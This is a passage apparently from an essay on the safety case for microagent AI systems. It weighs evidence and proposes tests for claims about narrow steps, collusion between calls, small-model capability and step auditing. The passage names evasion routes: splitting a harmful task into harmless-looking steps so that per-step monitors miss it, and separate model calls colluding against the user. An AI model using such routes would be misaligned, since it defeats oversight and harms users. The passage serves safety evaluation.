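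The argument for small models has the most direct evidence, but that evidence comes from one puzzle with a strategy supplied in advance. The evidence for auditing is limited, and the claims about collusion and overall safety are conjectures.

| Claim | Evidence so far | Test that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow steps limit harm | True of a single call if software restricts its output, but not of many calls together | Give a system harmful tasks made of harmless-looking steps, and compare how many of them step-by-step checks and a whole-task monitor stop |
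| Separate calls rarely collude | No direct test | Give some calls a reason to cooperate against the user, and see whether they agree on harmful answers more often than their ordinary correlated errors would explain |
| Small models suffice and lack dangerous abilities | The MAKER run supports the first half, while decomposition can add abilities that single calls lack | Run the same tests of dangerous abilities on the small model alone and on the complete system |
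| People or programs can audit every step | Ought's participants detected some false arguments | Hide harmful steps in a long run, and measure how many the auditors find, how many false alarms they raise and how long they take |
| The whole is safer than one powerful model | No direct comparison | Give both systems the same tasks, tools and opportunities to do harm, and count harmful outcomes |

The last comparison is fair only if both systems complete about the same amount of useful work. Otherwise, a collection of microagents could seem safer than a powerful model just because it fails at most tasks.
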